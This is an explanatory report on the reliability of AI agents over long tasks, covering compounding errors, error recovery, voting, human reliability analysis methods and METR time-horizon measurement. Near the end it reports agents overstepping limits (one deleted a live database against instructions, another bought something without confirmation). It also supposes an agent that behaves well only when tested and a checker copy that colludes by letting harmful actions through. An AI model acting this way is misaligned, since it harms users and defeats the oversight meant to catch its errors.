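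When accuracy declines over a run, lowering the error rate also extends an agent's horizon by less. Halving a steady error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete half the time, but halving the second agent's error rate at every step raises that length only from about 38 steps to 61, because the longer task includes later, less reliable steps. The agent's success rate on the 100-step task rises from 5% to 22%. Keeping the error rate at its initial 1% throughout, instead of halving it, would raise the success rate to 37%.

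## Error recovery, checking and redundancy

The formula pⁿ assumes that every mistake is final. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same assumption in a well-known argument against language models. He explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that each token a model writes has some chance of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If that chance is always e and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens stays reasonable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

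LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" but kept the conclusion. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated it in September 2025. ("Auto-regressive" means that the model bases each token on the ones before it.)

With an error rate of 1% per token, almost no 1,000-token answer would be right. Current models have much lower error rates. For example, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with 80% accuracy in the single-turn test by Sinha and colleagues. If it wrote ten tokens per number, it made about one fatal error per 100,000 tokens. But a smaller e only delays the exponential decline, so this doesn't refute LeCun's argument. Models can avoid the decline only if at least one of his two premises is wrong.

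### Independent errors and no way back

Success can decline exponentially even when steps are dependent, since the multiplication rule still holds. LeCun's argument requires the conditional error rate to stay above some minimum, where that rate is the chance of an error at each token given that all earlier tokens were correct. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and halves every 100 tokens, because the text already written leaves fewer ways to go wrong. The chance of a correct answer then levels off at about 23%, however long the answer gets.

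*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors in long answers are concentrated in a small share of the tokens. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. The paper calls these key tokens and gives them their own error rate, e_key, while the other tokens have error rate e_non. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then roughly (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of key tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the rest are always right, it succeeds 40% of the time. With a 1% error rate on every token, it would succeed 0.004% of the time.

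But if 9% of tokens are always key, success still falls exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues' argument therefore also requires k, the number of key tokens, to grow more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates on one benchmark. The hypothesis seems less plausible for agents than for prose, since a trip with twice as many bookings has about twice as many decisions to get right.

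The error rate may also depend on how the user words the task. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes mistakes on repetitive tasks such as arithmetic to small inaccuracies in the model's attention mechanism that add up until they cross a threshold. Its formula has two parameters that vary with both the prompt and the model. The formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on various tasks, with some exceptions.

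The premise that a model cannot recover from an error looks weaker. Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, asked LeCun whether models might feel a "gravitational pull towards the truth", because true statements are common in their training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model on most of the questions people ask, but there are so many possible prompts that some will be unlike anything in training, and the model will then produce nonsense. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that unfamiliar text is not necessarily incoherent or false.

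LeCun's reply addresses why models make errors but leaves open whether they can recover from them. A model that has written a wrong number can write "that's not right" a few lines later and redo the sum. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, concludes that the algebra is correct, but that it is still an open empirical question whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems that can check their output.

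### The effective error rate

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on a proportion e of steps, and catches and repairs a proportion d of its mistakes before they ruin the task. Each step then ruins the task with probability e(1 − d), so the multiplication rule gives the probability of completing n steps as S = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ, or about exp(−ne(1 − d)).

The table shows what recovery does for an agent with a 1% error rate per step.

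| Share of errors repaired (d) | Effective error rate | Steps at 50% success | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 | 90% |

Raising d, the proportion of errors that are caught and corrected, from 90% to 99% makes the horizon ten times longer, even though the agent makes mistakes just as often. Raising it from zero to 50% only doubles the horizon. The horizon depends on the proportion of errors that go uncorrected, so the last few percentage points of recovery matter most, just as the last few points of per-step reliability do.

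Some errors can't be repaired, however. An agent can correct a wrong date in a calendar, but it can't unsend an email or recover a payment to a fraudster. If 5% of errors are of this kind, d can't exceed 95%, and even perfect checking lengthens the horizon only 20-fold. Raising the repair rate for the other errors from 90% to 99% then makes the horizon only 2.4 times longer, whereas it would become ten times longer if every error were repairable.

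*SecondChance* (2026) tests how agents recover from their own tool-use errors. It labels a repair possible if it demonstrates a working fix by carrying it out, impossible if it shows that no fix exists under stated assumptions, and unknown otherwise. It also scores whether the agent told the user about the error, which matters most when the agent can't undo it.

Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose an agent repairs 99% of its errors, but its checks lead it to spoil one in every thousand correct steps. These spoiled steps then cause most of its failures, raising its effective error rate from 0.01% to about 0.11% and cutting its horizon from 6,931 steps to about 640.

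### How many errors agents repair

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured error recovery in records of agents doing ordinary computer work, such as browsing websites and editing spreadsheets. Two AI models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The 1,259 runs contained 1,403 errors, and the agents repaired 725 of these errors without outside help. Half of the repairs took no more than two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78.

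The agents repaired 55% of errors on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. If every other error were fatal, recovery at these rates would make horizons only 2.2 and 1.5 times as long. The web runs also used a different model, and their records had no screenshots, which may have hidden some repairs. The difference in repair rates may therefore not be due to the type of task.

Newer models do seem to recover from errors more often. On desktop tasks where all three models tested made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. By the formula, this improvement alone would lengthen the horizon about 1.6-fold. The newest model in the study was Kimi K2.5, so the best agents of late 2026 may well do better.

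The agent completed 60% of tasks when it repaired all of its errors, 18% when it repaired only some, and 21% when it repaired none. This is roughly what we would expect if one unrepaired error usually ruins a task. But some runs succeeded despite unrepaired errors, and 40% of the runs in which the agent repaired every error still failed, so these recovery rates are only a rough guide to d.

After repairing one error, agents repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 48% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. Alternatively, some types of error may always be easy to repair. In that case, a single average for d would hide a group of errors that agents hardly ever fix.

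Agents are probably worse at catching errors that their tools don't report. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models, over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even 59% may overstate how well they detected these faults, because they also reported problems in 27% of cases where there were none. Asking the models to check after each tool call did not close the gap. Versions of the models trained to reason changed their plans more often than the ordinary versions, but noticed fewer faults and recovered no more often.

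An agent can't repair an error it hasn't noticed, so d can't exceed the detection rate. At 91% detection, recovery could lengthen the horizon at most 11-fold, and at 59%, at most 2.4-fold. An agent may also notice an error and fail to repair it, so *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) scores detection and repair separately. In its test, agents such as GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resume their own failed runs without being warned that anything is wrong.

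An agent's own mistakes, such as misreading a date, often produce no error message. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites evidence that agents are worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones. *ParaRecover* (2026), another test of recovery, includes a harder level for mistakes that go unnoticed and spread to later rounds of work, by which time the agent may have several errors to fix.

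Much of the recovery software that developers now use is useful mainly for errors that agents already notice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists examples from Google, LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic that all respond to failed tool calls. Google's software retries the tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on what went wrong.

*AgentRewind* (2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring both its working files and its record of the conversation. Restoring the record should also limit self-conditioning, since the agent no longer sees its mistakes. The system raised success rates on long tasks with several models. But the agent still has to realise that it should go back, and returning to a checkpoint cannot undo what has already happened outside the computer.

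### Voting among samples

According to *The Horizon Gap*, researchers have put far more effort into adding agents than into improving a single agent's error correction. The simplest way to use extra agents is to ask each one the same question and take the most common answer.

Suppose each answer independently has a probability e = 1% of being wrong. A majority vote among three answers is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and the probability of that is 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or about 0.03%. This assumes the wrong answers agree with each other. If they differ, there is no majority, and the system can generate new answers. Voting on every step requires three times as many answers but lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300.

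Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model chooses between two options and is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of three independent answers is wrong 65% of the time. The agents also have to vote before any of them acts, because otherwise three agents asked to book a flight could each buy a ticket.

### Errors that all the voters share

The 0.03% figure holds only if the errors are independent. A backup system is of little use if whatever disables the main system disables the backup too, and engineers have long worried about such "common-cause failures". Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the example of two pressure sensors that both miss a dangerous rise in pressure because solids have blocked the pipe they share.

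The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the most widely used way to calculate the effect. It divides each component's failures into independent ones and a proportion, β, that affect every component at once. If an agent has a 1% error rate and β is 10%, then 0.1% of steps have a shared error and each answer has a further 0.9% chance of an independent one. A majority vote of three answers then fails with a probability of about βe + 3((1 − β)e)², which is 0.1% + 0.024%, or about 0.12%, roughly four times the rate if all errors were independent.

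| Answers per step | Failure rate, independent errors | Steps at 50% success | Failure rate, 10% shared | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 | 0.12% | 560 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 | 0.10% | 690 |

If errors are independent, voting among five answers instead of three makes the horizon 30 times longer. If 10% of errors are shared, the same change lengthens the horizon by less than a quarter, because voting can't remove the shared errors, which occur on 0.1% of steps. In general, voting can't lengthen the horizon by more than a factor of 1/β, where β is the fraction of errors that are shared. That limit is ten in this case and would be two if half the errors were shared.

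A checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values of β from 0.5% to 10% for industrial safety equipment, depending on the component and the precautions taken. An older checklist goes up to 30%. β is probably higher for several answers from one language model, which share almost everything that Rausand and Lundteigen warn about, including design, software and procedures. In Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment, for example, seven runs skipped the same eight rounds, so a vote among them would have skipped those rounds too.

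Arbuzov and colleagues cite a study in which taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems by 17.9 percentage points. They distinguish slips in reasoning, which differ from one attempt to the next, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same error every time. Voting this way helps only with the slips. They know of no measure that predicts which kind of error a task will produce.

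The same limit applies when a model checks its own work. If it has misunderstood what the user wants, it will probably misunderstand it again when checking. Engineers address this problem with diversity, which for an agent could mean using a different model or rewording the question. A check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up the booking on the airline's website, should share even fewer of the original model's errors.

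### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could reliably manage only five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

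MAKER makes separate calls to a language model for each move. Each prompt contains only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so no long history can interfere with the answer. The model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then uses the position from that answer for the next move. It also throws away any response that is too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that such responses often came from muddled reasoning.

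If voting stops once one answer leads by k votes, and the right answer has probability p and only one rival, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). At 99% reliability per vote, the system would have a 34% chance of completing the puzzle with a required lead of three votes, and a 99% chance with a lead of four. Each one-vote increase in the lead allows a task about 99 times longer with the same chance of success, so k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. The total cost therefore grows as s × ln s, and a task with a billion steps would cost roughly 1,500 times as much as one with a million.

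This works only because the steps are small. The cost grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call, since two long sequences rarely match unless both are correct. At 99.9% reliability per step, asking for 10,000 steps per call instead of one would cost over 10,000 times as much.

Meyerson's team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training that made roughly one error per thousand moves. On its own, it would probably have failed within about a thousand moves. When the team sampled answers for each move until one led by three votes, the model completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

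Before the full run, the team tested the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and it got none wrong both times. This is weak evidence that its errors were independent. If the model made one error per thousand moves and 10% of errors were shared, we would expect only about one move to be wrong both times, and would see none about a third of the time. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict, although discarding suspect responses reduced the problem. One move took 18 votes because the model kept making the same mistakes. The right answer was still slightly more common and eventually won, but if a wrong answer had been more common on even one of the million moves, the whole run would probably have failed.

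The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied a strategy that determines every move, so the model only had to carry it out. A short list of numbers fully describes the position, it is always clear whether two answers match, and a rejected move has no consequences. The researchers also knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate in advance. An ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle too, but they wanted to test long execution, not find a solution.

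In a smaller experiment, the system had to work out the steps itself. Agents voted on how to split a multiplication into simpler parts, then on the answers to those parts. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% with six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single correct answer, while two good programmers fixing the same fault may write different code. A vote on their work needs a judge to decide which solutions are equivalent, and the judge can make mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems people can divide into steps small enough for the method to work.

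## What human reliability analysis offers for AI agents

Nuclear engineers estimated how often people fail at multi-step procedures long before language models existed. Operators in a power station follow written instructions and check one another's work, so a safety assessment has to include the chance that somebody makes a mistake and nobody catches it. Engineers call the methods for estimating this chance human reliability analysis. One of the main difficulties is that people who check each other tend to miss the same things, and the same problem limits voting among agents.

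### How THERP works

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP. Swain and Guttmann set it out in 1983 in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. THERP is essentially the multiplication rule with corrections for working conditions, dependence and recovery.

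Suppose a technician has to put a cooling pump back into service after maintenance. The analyst breaks the job into steps, such as finding the right page of the procedure, opening the right valve and switching on the pump. For each step, the analyst takes a nominal error probability from the handbook's tables, say 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.1% (invented numbers), and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, time pressure and badly designed controls. If time pressure doubles each one, they become 0.4%, 0.4% and 0.2%.

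To combine the figures, the analyst draws a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure. Here the exact total is 0.997%. Bell and Holroyd (2009) explain in *Review of human reliability assessment methods* that when every error probability is 1% or less, the analyst can add up only the main failure paths, which here gives 1%.

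THERP also emphasizes recovery more than most other methods do, so the analyst asks who might catch the mistake. Suppose a supervisor checks the finished job and normally misses 1% of mistakes. If the two people's errors are independent, the job ends with an uncaught mistake 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time.

But the supervisor may have read the same misleading label as the technician, or may trust the technician and only glance at the valve. THERP therefore has five levels of dependence, and the analyst chooses one based on how closely the two actions are related in time, place and function. In the formulas below, N is the probability that the second person fails if the two actions are independent.

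| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses an error | With N = 1% | Errors that get through | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% | 6,931 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 6% | 0.06% | 1,160 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 15% | 0.15% | 460 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 50.5% | 0.5% | 137 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% | 69 |

The last column applies the same figures to an agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and has a checker at every step. Under high dependence, errors get past the checker about fifty times as often as they would if it were independent, and the check only doubles the agent's horizon.

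A more careful checker barely changes this. Under the formula for high dependence, half of all errors get past the checker automatically, and the checker has its usual chance, N, of missing each of the rest. If N falls from 1% to 0.1%, the checker still misses 50.05% of errors. A check can therefore lengthen the horizon at most twofold under high dependence, sevenfold under moderate and 20-fold under low, much as the beta-factor model limits the benefit of voting.

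Agents that check their own work seem to be near the high-dependence level. Duan and colleagues measured repair rates of 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Under high dependence, a checker that would miss 1% of errors if it worked independently would catch 49.5%.

The fixed shares in the formulas (5%, 14% and 50%) are little more than guesses. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

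Yang and Park try to measure dependence instead. If c is how often the second action fails after the first has failed, the degree of dependence is (c − N)/(1 − N). They applied this to students starting up a simulated reactor and list eight pairs of actions, with estimates from 20% to 100%.

These estimates are very rough, because only one or two students out of 12 to 16 got both actions in each pair wrong. Yang and Park also couldn't measure N, so they assumed it was 0.1%, even though students failed some actions far more often. About a third of all students failed one action, compared with 53% of those who had already failed an earlier one. With N at 0.1%, this implies 53% dependence, but with N at 33% it implies only 30%. The true figure is probably between the two, because the overall failure rate already includes some dependence.

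### Quicker methods, and how accurate they are

THERP takes a lot of time and expertise, so engineers have developed quicker methods. In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the analyst assigns the task to one of nine general types, each with a nominal error probability, and then looks for any of 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how much of that maximum applies.

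Bell and Holroyd illustrate HEART with the task of restoring a system to its original state by following a procedure, which has a nominal error probability of 0.3%. Inexperience can triple this, but the analyst judges that only 40% of the effect applies, so the multiplier is 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 1.8. Using a technique opposite to the familiar one multiplies the probability by 6, and misjudging the risk multiplies it by 3.4. The final estimate is 11%, about 37 times the nominal figure. Nearly all of that increase comes from the analyst's judgement, and Bell and Holroyd warn that two analysts could reach very different answers for the same task. HEART also doesn't account for dependence between errors.

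SPAR-H, which the NRC uses, starts from two error probabilities, 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies these by up to eight factors, including stress, training and available time, and then applies THERP's dependence levels. Simple multiplication can give probabilities above 100%, so the current version in effect multiplies the odds of failure instead. If the factors multiply to 200, a 1% diagnosis error becomes 67% rather than 200%.

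In the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM), the analyst rates the working conditions and uses them to judge how much control the operator has over the situation, before estimating how likely an error is. CREAM belongs to a second generation of methods that engineers began developing in the 1990s. When Bell and Holroyd reviewed these methods, nobody had yet validated them against data.

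The older methods have done reasonably well in tests. Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 study in which Kirwan and colleagues asked thirty practitioners to estimate error probabilities for thirty tasks, without telling them the true values. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method, JHEDI. The estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values. None of the methods was clearly best, and practitioners could have used each one more consistently.

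The NRC later took part in a larger test, the International HRA Empirical Study, which compared predictions with how real crews performed in a control-room simulator in Norway. But simulators are of limited use for checking small probabilities. The study had 14 crews, and if an action fails 1% of the time, there is only a 13% chance that at least one of them will fail it.

### Error management and safety targets in aviation

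Airlines also try to reduce the harm from errors they know will happen. They use an approach called threat and error management, in which a threat is a hazard from outside the crew, such as a storm or a mistaken instruction from air traffic control, and an error is something the crew gets wrong. Either can put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as approaching the runway too fast, from which the crew can still recover. Observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record each threat and error and how the crew responded.

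Researchers could keep similar records for agents. In the work trip example, a booking site that returns the wrong price would be a threat, and typing the wrong date would be an error. A wrong date in the calendar would be an undesired state if no one had paid for a flight yet. By counting these separately, researchers could tell whether an agent fails because it makes many errors or because it seldom repairs them. They can't tell this from the end-to-end success rate.

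Engineers set numerical targets for the aircraft itself. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a single such failure in 30 years. One urban train system limited its safety-critical processor to one failure per trillion hours.

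The aviation target covers only catastrophic failures, so an aircraft with a faulty reading light can still meet it. The pⁿ formula counts all failures equally, but an agent that fails 10% of its tasks harmlessly may be much safer than one that fails 1% of them by deleting a company's records. The airliner limit that Littlewood and Strigini quote also excludes software faults, which they think is unreasonable. They then ask whether anyone could prove that software meets such a limit.

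### How much failure-free testing can prove

If a system fails with probability e on each trial, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is about exp(−ne), which is 5% when ne is about 3. After n trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, or about 4,700 if one does.

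The multiplication rule doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. To show that an agent completes at least 90% of 1,000-step tasks, testers need 29 flawless runs, or 29,000 steps. Testing the steps separately instead would require showing that the per-step error rate is below about 0.01%, which takes some 30,000 flawless steps. It would also miss any decline in accuracy during a long run.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer should put the probability that the system survives another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 90% sure that it will survive those 1,000 hours, the observer needs 9,000 failure-free hours. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, testers would first have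 to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time increased nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. If agents improved in the same way, cutting the error rate 22-fold, enough to raise success on a task from 10% to 90%, would take roughly 350 times as much testing. This estimate extrapolates from only one program, and developers improve agents mainly by training new models rather than by removing faults one at a time.

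Engineers can get around the limits on testing if they have other good reasons to trust a design, but Littlewood and Strigini found these reasons too weak for complex software. With the evidence then available, nobody could show that such software met the strictest targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached the same conclusion, even for systems that run several separately written programs as backups for one another, because engineers can't assume that these programs fail independently.

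### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply safety engineering to AI agents. The Princeton researchers reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, and drew up twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA's general-assistant questions and on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service.

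To measure consistency, they ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a given task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², and they averaged this over all tasks. An agent that always completes 60% of the tasks and never completes the others scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance on every task scores only 0.04, although both have the same average success rate. (With just five runs per task, chance alone would raise the second agent's measured score to about 0.23.)

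Consistency was modest for all the models, so agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers switched off the models' deliberate randomness where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in overall reliability over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability rather than measuring per-step reliability, and part of it depends on whether an agent takes the same actions and spends the same amount each time. An agent can complete more tasks without becoming more consistent, robust or predictable, so these results are compatible with the rapid growth in time horizons.

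Consistency can fall as an agent improves. If its success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50% and then to 90%, its consistency score goes from 0.64 to zero and back to 0.64. We therefore expect low consistency from agents that succeed about half the time on each task.

The robustness tests are similar to HEART's error-producing conditions, but they measure effects instead of relying on judgment. The tests made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats, and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the faulty tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse with reworded instructions. An analyst could convert such results into multipliers. For example, if rewording raises an agent's failure rate from 20% to 28%, the multiplier is 1.4.

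Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But on GAIA it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones, and for some of the newest models it was worse. A user would therefore still not know which answers to check.

The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can still have a good average. The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, as judged by an AI model. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

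Other researchers have done the reverse, using AI to study human error. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) simulates human teams with language-model agents, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) covers ways AI could update estimates of human error as conditions change. There doesn't seem to be a handbook like THERP for agents, with tables of error rates for common steps.

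### Where agents differ from human operators

Zero dependence would be a poor assumption when one copy of a model checks another, because the copies share most of their weaknesses, while two operators in a control room have different memories and habits. But dependence is much easier to measure between agents than between people, because researchers can run agents thousands of times.

Researchers could use Yang and Park's formula and estimate N by planting errors for the checker to find. Suppose the checker misses 1% of the planted errors but 40% of the errors the other copy makes on its own. The degree of dependence would be (0.40 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.01), or about 39%, which is close to THERP's high level. Some of this measured dependence might arise because the planted errors were easier to spot, so researchers would have to match them in difficulty to the copy's own errors.

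Using a different model as the checker should help, but probably less than we might hope. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Running these programs together improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for all the teams, so when one program fails, the others are more likely to fail too.

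The frequent release of new models is a bigger problem for anyone writing a handbook for agents. People's tendency to misread a dial changes little over the decades, so tables from 1983 are still useful. But developers replace models within months, and a new version can be worse in some respects, as the GAIA results on confidence show. Littlewood and Strigini had the same concern about repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, so testers need a long failure-free run afterward before they can rely on the earlier evidence.

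A developer's good record is also weaker evidence than it may seem. If we start with no opinion about a method and it succeeds n times out of n, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, that probability is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this formula is probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in important ways.

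Testers could repeat 3,000 trials for each release, since agents are fast and can run in parallel. Finding 3,000 different tasks that represent real use is harder. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Running those 26 tasks 115 times each would give about 3,000 trials, but would measure the agent's reliability only on those tasks.

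Popular models accumulate hours of use much faster than aircraft. If people used one version for ten million hours a day, it would reach a billion hours in 100 days. That could eventually show that catastrophic failures are very rare, but the public would be taking the risk in the meantime. It also wouldn't rule out a new situation that made every copy fail at once.

Agents can also do harm by taking actions outside the listed steps of a task. Bell and Holroyd note that critics of the older methods, including THERP, say they neglect errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong instead of leaving something out. Agents make such errors too. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. An analyst listing the steps of either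 task would have had no reason to include these actions.

Human reliability analysts generally assume that operators are trying to do their job. An agent may instead have learned a goal that its developers didn't intend, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that such an agent could still be consistent, robust and well calibrated. Greater reliability would make it more dangerous, because it would make fewer mistakes in pursuing the wrong goal. If it behaves well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, 3,000 failure-free trials are almost no evidence of what it will do in real use. If a second copy with the same goal checks its actions, that copy might deliberately let a harmful one through, which in THERP's terms is complete dependence.

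## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

Most of the evidence that AI can complete longer and longer tasks comes from METR's estimates of agents' time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and applied it to models released since 2019. METR has since changed its tasks twice and corrected its calculations once, so the same model can have several published horizons.

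### From test scores to a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. The original study used about 170 tasks. Each task has a clear goal, and software can check whether the agent has reached it.

METR then assigns each task a human completion time. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times it recorded while checking that the tasks worked.

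Next, the agent attempts every task six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The formula uses the logarithm of task length, so an increase from one minute to two counts the same as an increase from four hours to eight.

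Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure (the chance of failing divided by the chance of succeeding) by exp(β). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average β on the original tasks as roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. An agent with this slope and a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 86% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

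The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% one. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% point depends partly on how the agent does on tasks it usually fails. If a new model completes a few more very long tasks, the best-fitting curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

This may have happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes. The Decoder concludes that the model mainly does better on long tasks, but a flatter curve could give the same result without any real difference on short tasks.

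The 80% horizon also has more than one definition. A reply from METR's side in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, compares two definitions for what is probably the same model. The reanalysis puts the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's method, which comes closer to measuring the success rate on a randomly chosen task of a given length, gives 42 minutes. The second figure is lower because unusually hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

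METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. One of the original study's main authors, writing on METR's website, estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at every length. This agrees with the rule of three, under which 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

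### The horizons since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with a larger one called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. In March, it corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that penalises extreme values when fitting a curve. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

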